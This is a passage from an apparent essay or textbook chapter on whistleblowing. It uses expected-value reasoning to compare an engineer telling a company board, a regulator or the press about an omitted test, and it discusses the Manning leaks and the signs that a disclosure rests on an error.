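But she can tell the board first and still go elsewhere later. Suppose nothing is lost by waiting. At 95% confidence, telling the board and then, if it does not act, turning to the better of the other two options is worth about 66, compared with 49 for going straight to the press. At 80% confidence, going to the board and then a regulator is worth about 52. High confidence alone is therefore not a reason to start with a reporter, but an urgent danger might be, if no official could act in time.

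The recipient's ability to check the claim can also reverse the order. If the board would only ask the accused managers, and so act on only 10% of true claims, telling the board is worth 5 at 80% confidence. The regulator is the better first choice whenever the board would act on fewer than about 45% of true claims. Telling a regulator who cannot check the evidence, and acts on half of all false claims, is worth only 15, about the same as telling the press.

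A reporter who could reduce e from 50% to 5% would be worth 43, more than the board. A reporter might manage that if the proof were a public document that any expert could assess. But in this case the decisive fact is whether someone repeated the test, and that information is inside the lab.

### What would justify going further

Suppose the board investigates properly and rejects the complaint without showing her any new evidence. Her confidence should fall from 80% to about 68%. Telling a regulator is still worth 25, but going to the press is now worth −11. If the regulator also investigates and finds nothing, her confidence should fall to about 40%, and she should stop. If the board or the regulator shows her a sound repeat of the test, she should stop at once.

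The case for going to the press is stronger if nobody has looked into the omission. The board might not reply by a reasonable deadline, and the regulator might say it has no authority over the omission. Her confidence would then stay close to 80%, and publication would have a positive value again. She would also have met De George's requirement that she go through the company first. The *Halet* ruling would support the public interest in her information even if people were already debating the lab's honesty, though a European court cannot protect an employee in California.

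The engineer may still be wrong. If the lab did repeat the test and she had never heard about it, her belief was reasonable and Boot's standard would cover her. If she had told only the board, the mistake would probably have taken up a few hours of the directors' time.

### Signs of an error-driven disclosure

People who judge someone else's disclosure often cannot check the claim, but they can see how the person went about making it.

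It is a bad sign if the person never looked for an innocent explanation. The evaluator's question to the engineer took a few minutes and could have ended the matter. There can be good reasons not to ask, such as when asking would warn managers who might delete the records. In that case, the person can search the records themselves or tell the investigator which fact would prove them wrong.

A leaker can also go wrong by releasing more material than the claim needs. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, first told a superior that Iraqi police had detained, and possibly tortured, 15 people for printing critical literature. The superior told her to drop it. Manning later gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including 250,000 diplomatic cables. Delmas thinks that the disclosures greatly benefited public debate, but that Manning and WikiLeaks should have sorted and edited the cables.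 People can't weigh the harm of releasing files they haven't read. Someone who needs many documents to prove a pattern can give them to an investigator and publish only a summary.

Choosing a recipient who cannot check the claim is also suspicious when one who can is available. If the evaluator had posted her two success rates online on the first day, thousands of people might have agreed with her, but none of them could have known whether the lab had repeated the test.
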